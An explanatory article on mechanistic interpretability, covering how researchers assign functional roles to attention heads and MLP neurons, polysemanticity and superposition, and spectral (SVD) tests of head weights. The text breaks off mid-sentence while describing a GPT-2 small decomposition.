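# Attention heads and neurons that have no single functional role

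## Attention heads, neurons and the roles researchers give them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by working out what its parts compute. Researchers often explain a language model by listing the jobs its parts do, such as noticing a repeated word or copying a name. A *functional role* is a short description of such a job that predicts, for a stated set of inputs, when the part acts and what effect it has. Many parts do not fit a single role. Some respond to several things that seem unrelated, and some take up a job only after researchers have disabled another part.

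Attention heads and MLP neurons are *components*, which means that the architecture fixes them and their boundaries before training begins. Training may not give each one its own role, however.

### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the final vector at each position into logits, one score for every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reformulated this process around the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position, and much later work adopted this formulation. Every layer reads from the residual stream through a linear map and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream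 is the sum of the token's embedding and the earlier layers' results.

This additive form makes it practical to talk about roles, because a researcher can pick out the vector that one component contributed and inspect it, or remove it and run the rest of the model. But the stream is crowded. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are already about a hundred neurons for every dimension they write to. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons only clear space, by reading a direction and writing its negative.

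The residual stream's individual coordinates also have no special meaning, because the model behaves exactly the same if you rotate the stream and apply a matching rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to it.

### Attention heads

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. Their basic operation is to move information between positions: a head takes something from the stream at one token and writes it into the stream at another. In the usual presentation a head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matter only in pairs. Leaving aside a scaling constant and the mask that stops a position from looking ahead, the output of a head at position $i$ is

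$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\big)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The shares for each $i$ add up to one.

The product $W_Q^{T} W_K$ is the head's *QK matrix*, which determines which tokens the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$ is its *OV matrix*, which determines what the head copies from those tokens. A head's role therefore has two parts, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a head might attend to names without copying them. Both matrices are as wide as the residual stream but have low rank, because the head works internally in a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. A head can therefore read from and write to only a small subspace of the stream.

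### MLP neurons

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows each attention layer and processes every position separately. In the older design, a neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weight vector and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. It then multiplies its output weight vector by the result and adds the product to the stream. The neuron therefore detects one direction and writes one direction, and with ReLU it never adds a negative multiple of its output vector.

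Most recent open models do something slightly different. Their neurons are gated, usually in the form called SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces to a 2020 paper by Noam Shazeer and lists as standard in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A gated neuron has two input vectors instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation as

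$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\;(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

and the neuron adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, where $x$ is the stream after normalisation. Swish behaves roughly like ReLU. When $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is large and positive the gate is open, and the sign of the activation is then the sign of $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector on one input and subtract it on another.

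Suppose the gate vector detects that a verb is due next, while the other input vector and the output vector both represent the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron pushes the stream further towards or away from "review", whichever way it already leans. However, Swish is slightly negative for weakly negative inputs, so a gate that is only just closed reverses the neuron's effect instead of cancelling it.

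Researchers have begun to treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called *neuron poles*. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" only when its activation is negative, which adds the reverse of its output vector. Studying only the positive pole would miss this. Which pole ends up positive after training is arbitrary, however, because flipping the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

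### A circuit and its labels

The best-known role labels for attention heads come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated subject 99.3% of the time. Their main measure of performance was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56.

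Wang and colleagues were looking for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts that carries out a given behaviour. The main tool for finding one is *ablation*, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and seeing what changes. The crudest replacement is zero, but later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. They instead replaced outputs with their averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. A head ablated in this way still passes on the fact that a name is present, but not which name occurs twice.

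They also used path patching, a finer version of the same idea, which swaps in a head's output from an altered sentence but only along chosen routes through the model. This separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. Working backwards from the logits, they identified 26 heads in seven classes.

| Label | What the heads do in the Mary-and-John sentence |
|---|---|
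| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction | Supply the same position by another route, through the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Carry that information to the end of the sentence, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
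| Name mover | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name when the name movers are out of action |

The evidence for the "name mover" label is fairly typical of what researchers require before they assign a role to a head. The three name movers give an average of 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object, which supports the QK half of the role. For the OV half, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers pass the same test when the sign of the matrix is reversed.

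Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the missing name, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest of them backup name movers. That label describes how the heads behave after the ablation. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers guess that the model learned to compensate in this way because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

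The induction heads were hard to label for a different reason. Earlier work had described them as heads that, having seen A followed by B, raise the score of B when A appears again. In this circuit, the later heads use the induction heads' output mostly as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. The earlier label is still correct, since these heads do continue repeated sequences of random tokens, but nobody could have predicted this second use from it.

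With everything outside the circuit ablated, the 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Researchers call this agreement *faithfulness*. It does not establish that the circuit contains everything the model uses, and a search for damaging combinations of heads found large gaps. The account also left out the MLP layers. Ablating any one of them except the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour, so these later layers contribute to it, though researchers have not labelled their role.

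### From single neurons to superposition

Researchers were giving each component a single label before this work, starting with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying neurons individually, and reported that after thousands of hours of doing so they found the typical neuron understandable. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. One family of its neurons responds to curves, each neuron to a different orientation, and the team gave seven lines of evidence for this. For instance, images that they optimised to excite one of these neurons turned into curves. When they rotated a curve, one neuron's response faded as the next became active. They could also set the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and get something close to the original neurons. In later layers they found neurons for dog heads, which take input from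 neurons for eyes, snouts and fur.

Olah and colleagues treated features as the nodes of a circuit. These were meaningful directions in a layer's activations, and often turned out to be single neurons. Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads as nodes and noted that this was coarser, presumably partly because neurons in language models had proved hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues had left MLP layers out of the small models they analysed in 2021, and admitted to much less success in understanding those layers. Heads were easier to label, and researchers carried over the practice of giving each component one label without much argument about whether a head has only one job.

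*Zoom In* itself reported a counterexample to the practice of giving each neuron one role. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a subtle shape or texture they share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons *polysemantic*. They cause the most trouble when they connect to each other. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

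*Zoom In* suggested a possible reason why training produces neurons with no single role, based on an example from elsewhere in the same network. A neuron in one layer cleanly detected cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The paper named this *superposition* and suggested that it saves neurons, because cars and dogs rarely appear together and later layers can still tell them apart.

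Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the suggestion into a general hypothesis: networks store more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and unit direction $W_i$, the stored vector is $\sum_j x_j W_j$, and reading feature $i$ back with a dot product gives

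$$x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)$$

The second term is interference. It does little harm when features are sparse, because most of the other $x_j$ are then zero.

They tested this on very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, an active feature adds about 0.31 of its value to the output for each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 of its value to the output for each of the two features opposite. The ReLU removes the negative values.

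If features lie in directions that do not line up with the neurons, each neuron will respond to several features, as polysemantic neurons do. But polysemanticity is an observation about one neuron, while superposition concerns the number of features in a whole space and can occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed with toy models that superposition can arise in training, though they thought it "very unclear" what carried over to real networks.

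The field largely adopted the hypothesis anyway. In 2023, an OpenAI project had a model write explanations of neurons and found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The explanation is now in dispute. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the *Zoom In* team, which included Cammarata, had misread the car circuit, since nothing later in the network reads that combination of dog neurons as a car. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a middle position, expecting this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

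When a test finds no single role for a head or neuron, the reason may lie in the component, the test, or the choice of that component as the thing to explain. The cat-and-car neuron illustrates all three possibilities. It may have two jobs, in which case no single description will fit it. It may instead have one job that the tools of 2020 were too imprecise to find, though *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) observes that whether a neuron is judged to have one job can also depend on what one counts as a single concept. A third possibility is that cats and cars are each represented by a direction spread over many neurons, in which case this neuron may have no meaningful role on its own.

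## What counts as a single role, and the ways of lacking one

Whether the cat-and-car neuron has one role or several depends on what a role is. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a component's role by what activates it and by what follows once it is active, and prefer an explanation that covers both. What follows has two stages, because a component only adds a vector to the residual stream, and the rest of the model determines what comes of it. A full description of a role therefore has four parts:

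- the *trigger*: the inputs on which the component acts
- the *write*: what it adds to the residual stream
- the *use*: how that addition affects later components and the final logits
- the *scope*: the set of inputs over which the description holds

For a name mover in GPT-2 small, the trigger is a sentence whose next word should be a name. The write is the name that has appeared only once, the use is to raise that name's logit, and the scope is sentences with the same structure as the one about Mary and John. The use is listed separately because later components can use the same kind of output in different ways, as they do with the output of the induction heads in that circuit.

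A component has a single role when one short description covers all four parts. One description may be enough for one part while another part needs several, and the architecture makes this likely.

### One output for two subjects

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so its output varies only in sign and strength. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to push a model's behaviour one way. A neuron's vector could still promote two unrelated words at once, although Shone and Dunlap found this to be rare. For most neurons, the harder question is whether only one kind of context activates them.

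Unlike a neuron, an attention head can write in many directions, because its OV matrix turns each attended token into a different vector. A name mover head, for example, writes "Mary" in one sentence and "Tom" in another. This still counts as a single role because one rule, copying the attended name, covers all the outputs. A large variety of outputs is therefore not evidence that a head has many roles.

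Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (L28 n2760), which promotes "John" when its activation is negative, is hard to classify. Shone and Dunlap show it adding "John" for two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its triggers but has a single role if judged by its output. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John", so a researcher who relied on it would miss the one thing the two triggers share.

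The two triggers can be merged into one role, supplying "John" whenever "John" is the answer, only if that description predicts new cases. Otherwise every neuron with a readable output would have a single role by definition. The merged description is a good one if the neuron also acts for other well-known Johns, but if it acts only for Gospels and hacking tools, it has two triggers and one output. The two prompts aren't enough to tell which is true.

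Philosophers of representation have long faced a version of this problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal thing that carries information, from its *content*, which is what it represents. They list several candidates for what determines the content, including the vehicle's relation to inputs, to behaviour and to other vehicles. If inputs determine it, neuron L28 n2760 has at least two contents, but it may have only one if behaviour does.

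Tigges and colleagues take a position close to the third candidate. They characterise a neuron by the circuits it takes part in, tracing which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output. They treat similarity among the triggering texts as secondary. By this standard, the test for L28 n2760 is whether the same earlier neurons drive it for both facts and whether its output has the same effects afterwards.

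The scope matters as much as the other parts, and researchers often leave it unstated. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to Goodfire's work on neurons, testingthewaters noted that one aim of the field was to predict how models would behave in situations outside their training data. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary web text gives only weak support for such predictions. Labels can shift even within one experiment. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), labels agreed across repeated draws for 77–87% of attention heads.

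### Five situations behind "no single role"

When a researcher finds no single role for a component, there are five possible explanations. The component may have several separable roles, perform only part of a role, change its role with the input, have no measurable effect, or have an effect that no description predicts. *Unassigned component* is a neutral term for all five cases. It means that a stated test, on stated inputs, did not identify a single role for the component.

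Roles are separable if each has its own description and a researcher can disturb one without disturbing the other. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) uses a looser, causal test. It switches off one head by setting its queries, keys and values to zero, and measures how this changes the model's representation of contrasting pairs, such as a red square and a blue square. If $E_f(l,h)$ is the effect on feature $f$ of removing head $h$ in layer $l$, the head counts as polysemantic when

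$$|E_f(l,h)| > \tau$$

for more than one feature, such as colour and shape, where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers choose. A head that passes this test matters to both features, but it may not handle them separately. Moving all the information about an object from one place to another is a single job, and a head that did this would pass too.

A component that holds a *share* of a role can look the same when a researcher tests it alone. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, as

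$$a_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each neuron responds to both features and so seems to have two jobs, but the features are perfectly separate along directions that combine the two neurons: $(a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ is exactly $x_1$, and $(a_1 - a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ is exactly $x_2$. A better description of the first neuron would not help, because the researcher has picked the wrong unit. There is also no superposition, since there are as many neurons as features. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Neel Nanda's glossary, which says that superposition among neurons implies that they are polysemantic, but not the reverse.

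Several components may also hold complete copies of the same role. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads that help to settle the meaning of ambiguous words in two models, one with 14 million parameters and the other with 410 million. It scored each model on how well it matched judgments of how related two uses of a word are. Ablating heads reduced the smaller model's score by about 30 times as much as the larger model's. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and the paper offers overlap between their functions as one possible explanation. When heads are complete copies, ablating them one at a time makes each appear to have no role, even though its role can be described well.

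A component whose role *changes with the input* may be easy to describe on any one input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a head in a four-layer transformer that other researchers had found to serve different functions in different contexts. Ablating such a head shows that it matters, but not what it does. A researcher needs to find the condition that switches the role. If the condition is simple, the description can include it, as with a gated neuron that adds its output vector in one setting and subtracts it in another. It is then largely a choice of words whether to call this one conditional role or two roles.

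Claims that a component has *no measurable effect* depend on what researchers measure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* classes 35–63% of heads as sinks, meaning they put much of their attention on the first position in the text. This label describes only where the heads attend, though people often take it to mean that they do nothing. Conversely, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a head in the translation model EuroLLM 1.7B that attends strongly to a specific relation between words, but altering its attention did not produce a matching change in accuracy. The head may be redundant, later parts of the model may not use its output, or the accuracy test may be too coarse to detect its effect.

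In the remaining situation, the component has an *effect that no description predicts*. Removing it damages the model, but every proposed description of it fails on new inputs. This is the hardest of the five situations to establish, because a failed search does not rule out a description that nobody has tried. Tigges and colleagues include it among three ways in which the study of individual neurons might have failed. In one of the others, the meaningful units are groups or directions. In the other, each neuron responds strongly to inputs too mixed for any short description. They tested the three possibilities separately, and for this one they checked whether descriptions alone could predict when and how strongly a neuron would fire.

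### A head that continues sequences and forms acronyms

Head 0 in layer 12 (L12H0) of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, combines several of these situations. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) first picked it out for a single role, which is to promote "Tuesday" when given "Monday" and "February" when given "January". They found such heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and L12H0 scored highest in its model.

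The score came from the weights. Gould and colleagues took tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. They passed each token $t$ through the embedding matrix $W_E$, the first MLP layer and the head's OV matrix, and then converted the result to logits with the output matrix $W_U$:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

A head passed the test for a token if the next item in the sequence scored higher than any other item in that sequence. Heads that passed for more than half of the tokens counted as successor heads. The test is good evidence about what a head writes, but it doesn't measure where the head attends. It also compares only tokens from the same sequence, so it could not have revealed any role unrelated to sequences.

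Gould and colleagues then sampled ordinary text, taking 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large training dataset. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average, and they collected the positions where this made the model's prediction worse. They also looked at the positions where removing this head lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head did. Most of the head's useful contributions followed four rules.

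| Behaviour | When Gould and colleagues counted it |
|---|---|
| Successorship | The correct next token follows, in its sequence, one of the five tokens the head attends to most: "B" after "boxazomycin A and" |
| Acronym | The correct token is an acronym whose last letter begins the most-attended word: "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (" |
| Copying | The correct token has already appeared and is among the five most-attended tokens |
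| Greater-than | Successorship does not apply, but the correct token comes later in a sequence than one of the five: "third" when the head attends to "first" |

Successorship accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in prediction error. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% came from positions that fit none of the four rules. Copying was rare among the positions where this head mattered most.

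The greater-than behaviour may not be a separate role. The head's weights favour items that come after the right answer over items that come before it, so an imprecise successor operation would sometimes promote "third" when it should promote "second". The rule also counts greater-than behaviour only where successorship is absent, which is where such errors would appear. However, Gould and colleagues isolated internal features that drive exact succession and do not have this bias, so the head must also be using some other numerical information.

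Acronyms are much harder to merge with succession, because taking a word's first letter is a different operation from moving one step along a sequence. Gould and colleagues called L12H0 the cleanest example of polysemantic behaviour yet identified in a large language model. It surprised them, because superposition should favour combining features that rarely occur together, and these two tasks can arise in the same context. For example, "The First Limited Corporation" could be followed by "Second" or "FLC".

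By the four-part definition, L12H0 has several triggers and several rules for what it writes, whereas the John neuron has one output. Gould and colleagues call a component like L12H0 *interpretably polysemantic* because it performs several distinct, understandable functions. Their rules classify only cases where the head helped, and do not establish that anyone could remove its acronym behaviour and leave succession intact. The 28.7% still has no description. "No single role" can therefore mean different things for different parts of one head's behaviour.

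### Where one job ends and another begins

Gould and colleagues could have counted eleven behaviours instead of four by treating each of the eight kinds of sequence as its own job. They grouped the eight together because of evidence from inside the network. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the first MLP layer and found features for position in a sequence, counted modulo 10, so that "2", "32", "February" and "second" share a feature. They also trained a linear classifier on numerals alone to identify this position, and it was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences.

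They then tried to change the position directly by subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the feature for 7. As predicted, this made the head promote "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20–29 and 53% for months. The edits did not work for days of the week or letters. So the network treats many of these sequences alike, but the description "continues sequences" may cover some that it handles differently.

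The problem of *grain* is how finely to divide what a component does before counting its roles. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between finding roles for given components and finding components for given roles. In the second approach, the analyst chooses the grain. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), for instance, starts with a set of cognitive functions and questions labeled by function, trains a classifier on the outputs of attention heads, and scores how much each head contributes to each function. The method allows one head to serve several functions, but if two of the chosen functions rely on the same operation, a head that performs only that operation will get two labels.

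An analyst's concept can also be too broad. *Start Making Sense(s)* found that heads in the 14-million-parameter model helped with ambiguous words, but their behaviour was less robust to changes in a word's position or part of speech. The paper suggests that these heads may be doing lower-level jobs that serve disambiguation, and that heads in the larger model are better candidates for the general role. That explanation is speculative, but the experiment shows that researchers can test a label by varying something that should not matter to the role and checking whether the behaviour persists.

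*DeAR* (2026) tries to avoid fixing the categories in advance. It generates phrases describing each head in the last four layers of a vision-language model's image network, then clusters the phrases with an algorithm that does not need to know the number of clusters. It also scores how specialised each head is and calls heads with intermediate scores "mixed". This removes one choice, but the clusters still consist of phrases in human language, and someone still has to decide which scores count as "mixed".

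All these choices involve a trade-off between accuracy and brevity. Researchers can describe any component accurately if they list enough alternatives, or briefly if they use a vague enough phrase. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that methods which force a single description onto each neuron produce vague generalisations that miss its specific activation patterns. The number of roles a neuron has therefore depends partly on how much accuracy researchers will give up for a shorter description.

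Cammarata, who argues that most neurons have one main job, accepts that the number of jobs depends on how one counts them. One neuron in a language model responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines, so it looks broader if weak activations count. Some of its apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be places where "boat" was about to come next, which the analysis tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Another neuron first detected "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". The last phrase does not contain "iy", but the neuron's training history connects it to the other two. Cammarata thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more than whether to call them one thing.

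Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best one may vary with the purpose. Sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries split features into finer ones, and this need not be a defect, though researchers often treat it as one.

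The number of roles is still not arbitrary, because once researchers have fixed a purpose, they can test whether a description serves it. The description "adds John" is enough to predict which word L28 n2760 will promote. But a researcher trying to remove the model's information about password crackers needs to know more, because switching off the neuron would also remove part of the model's answer about the Gospel.

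### Testing each role separately in BERT

Researchers faced the problem of multiple labels well before the current dispute over neurons. Much of the early work on attention heads concerned BERT, a 2018 Google language model whose standard small version has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Studies typically gave each head one label, using different criteria for different roles. One study called a head "local" if it attended most to a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time, but "syntactic" if it beat a simple baseline by at least 10% at finding grammatical relations.

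Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, replaced these with a single score and tested every role separately, so that a head could receive several labels or none. For each role they defined a *sieve*, the set of tokens to which a head with that role should attend. The local sieve contained the tokens within two positions of the current one, and the syntactic sieve contained the words grammatically linked to it. The block sieve was the rest of the same sentence, and the delimiter sieve was the special markers that BERT's input format adds at the start of the input and at the ends of sentences. The score for a role was

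$$\beta = \frac{\text{average attention per token in the sieve}}{\text{average attention per token in the whole input}}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. Pande and colleagues assigned a head a role if its mean score was significantly above 3, at the 5% level, in a statistical test over 1,000 inputs. They used a test because a few unusual sentences could raise a simple average above 3. They chose the threshold themselves, but few heads were borderline, with only 1.8% of the p-values between 0.05 and 0.95.

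The same threshold can require different amounts of attention. In a 30-token input, a head needs to put half of its attention on a five-token local sieve to score 3, but only a fifth on two delimiter markers for the same score. This may partly explain why the delimiter role was so common.

Pande and colleagues applied the method to BERT models they had fine-tuned for four language tasks. On average, 73.43% of heads had the delimiter role, and 9.37%, or about 13 of the 144, had none of the four roles. An average of 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local, ranging from 42.1% to 88.8% across the tasks. When they split the roles more finely, one head in layer 7 had eight of them at once.

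Heads that score as both local and syntactic probably do one job rather than two. Grammatically related words tend to be close together, so a head that simply attends to neighbouring words will score well on both measures. Pande and colleagues gave this explanation and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 between the two scores. Heads that attended to a verb's subject or object also tended to be local in one particular direction. Telling the two roles apart would require sentences in which the related word is far away.

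Their labels also describe only where a head attends, so a head with eight labels might still copy the same kind of information in every case. A head with no label might have a large effect through a role that nobody tested.

The 2026 translation study, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, also checks whether accuracy improves when researchers force a head to attend to a chosen relation between words. It found some "general-purpose" heads, including two in EuroLLM 1.7B, that helped across different relations, language pairs and linguistic problems. It suggests that what these heads add to the residual stream shares a common component. If so, a head could be given several labels for where it attends while making much the same contribution each time.

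## Spectral tests: splitting a head's weights into directions

L12H0, the Pythia head that both continues sequences and forms acronyms, uses one QK matrix and one OV matrix for everything it does. If its tasks are separable, those matrices might split into pieces that each handle one task. Spectral tests look for these pieces using *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler ones. The tests start from the weights, so researchers don't have to guess the tasks in advance.

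### Singular value decomposition

The simplest kind of matrix has rank one. It has the form $\sigma\,u\,v^{T}$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length one and $\sigma$ is a positive number. Multiplying it by a vector $x$ gives

$$\sigma\,(v \cdot x)\,u$$

so the matrix measures how much of the direction $v$ there is in $x$ and outputs a proportional amount of the direction $u$. The output lies along $u$ whatever $x$ is.

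SVD writes a matrix $M$ as a sum of these rank-one maps:

$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_k$. The numbers $\sigma_k$ are the *singular values*, which together make up the matrix's *spectrum*. Each pair of $u_k$ and $v_k$ is a *singular direction*, numbered by the size of its singular value. A head in GPT-2 small has an internal space of 64 dimensions, so the sum has at most 64 terms.

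For an OV matrix, each term reads the direction $v_k$ from the attended token and writes the direction $u_k$ into the residual stream. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, applied this decomposition to the image half of CLIP. Because CLIP places pictures and captions in a shared space, they could match each written direction to phrases. The top direction of one head matched "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and that of another matched "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". However, their matching algorithm favors phrases that resemble the ones it has already picked, so a direction with two unrelated meanings could look more coherent than it is.

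For a QK matrix, SVD splits the attention score of each pair of tokens into a sum:

$$x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

A term raises the score when the attending token contains $u_k$ and the other token contains $v_k$. It also raises the score when both tokens have negative dot products with those directions, so a single term can link two quite different pairs of features. Researchers have treated a neuron's two poles separately for the same reason.

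The terms do not interact within the sum, but they all pass through the head's single softmax. When one term increases the attention on a token, it leaves less for the tokens to which other terms give high scores.

### Steep and flat spectra

A spectrum is steep if the first few singular values are much larger than the rest, and flat if all the values are similar in size. Neither the shape of the spectrum nor the number of large singular values is enough to determine how many roles a head has.

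The singular values of a head's OV matrix don't determine how many roles the head has. A matrix that copies everything it reads from a 64-dimensional subspace at the same strength has 64 equal singular values, yet "copy what you attend to" describes the whole matrix. A matrix with only one non-zero singular value can still respond to two unrelated features, $a$ and $b$, if its read direction is $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The spectrum does limit how varied a head's output can be. A matrix with one dominant direction adds nearly the same vector every time, much as a neuron does.

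*Effective rank* is an estimate of how many directions a matrix really uses, but researchers give the name to different quantities. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use it for the number of singular values that are not zero. A common alternative is the *stable rank*,

$$\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

which ignores small singular values almost completely. Another is the exponential of the spectrum's entropy, after dividing the singular values by their total. Suppose one singular value is 10 and the other 63 are all 1. The effective rank is then 64 by the first definition, 1.63 by the second and about 53 by the third, so a statement that a head "uses few directions" means little without the definition.

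Equal singular values cause a more basic problem, because they leave the directions themselves undetermined. Suppose $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = \sigma$. Choose any angle $\theta$ and rotate the two output directions together:

$$u_1' = \cos\theta\, u_1 + \sin\theta\, u_2, \qquad u_2' = -\sin\theta\, u_1 + \cos\theta\, u_2$$

Rotate $v_1$ and $v_2$ by the same angle to get $v_1'$ and $v_2'$. When you multiply everything out, the cross terms cancel:

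$$\sigma\,(u_1' v_1'^{T} + u_2' v_2'^{T}) = \sigma\,(u_1 v_1^{T} + u_2 v_2^{T})$$

When two singular values are equal, SVD determines only the plane that contains the two corresponding directions. Rotating the pair within that plane gives an equally valid decomposition, so the software's choice among them is arbitrary. For example, if a head moves names along one direction and dates along another at exactly the same strength, SVD may return two mixtures of names and dates. Each mixture would look polysemantic even though the head keeps names and dates separate.

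When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate their singular directions a lot. For example, if a two-by-two matrix has 1.01 and 1.00 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing both zeros to 0.01 rotates its singular directions by about 32 degrees. Labels for individual directions are therefore least reliable where the singular values are close together, which makes the method hard to apply to a head with two equally strong jobs.

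### A learned mask over the directions of GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues decomposed every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small to find which singular directions the model needs for a given task.

They began with the biases, which are constant vectors that GPT-2 adds to its queries, keys, values and outputs. SVD applies to a matrix alone, so they put a 1 at the front of every residual stream vector and enlarged each matrix to hold the biases as well. If the query is $W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and the key is $W_K x_j + b_K$, the enlarged QK matrix is

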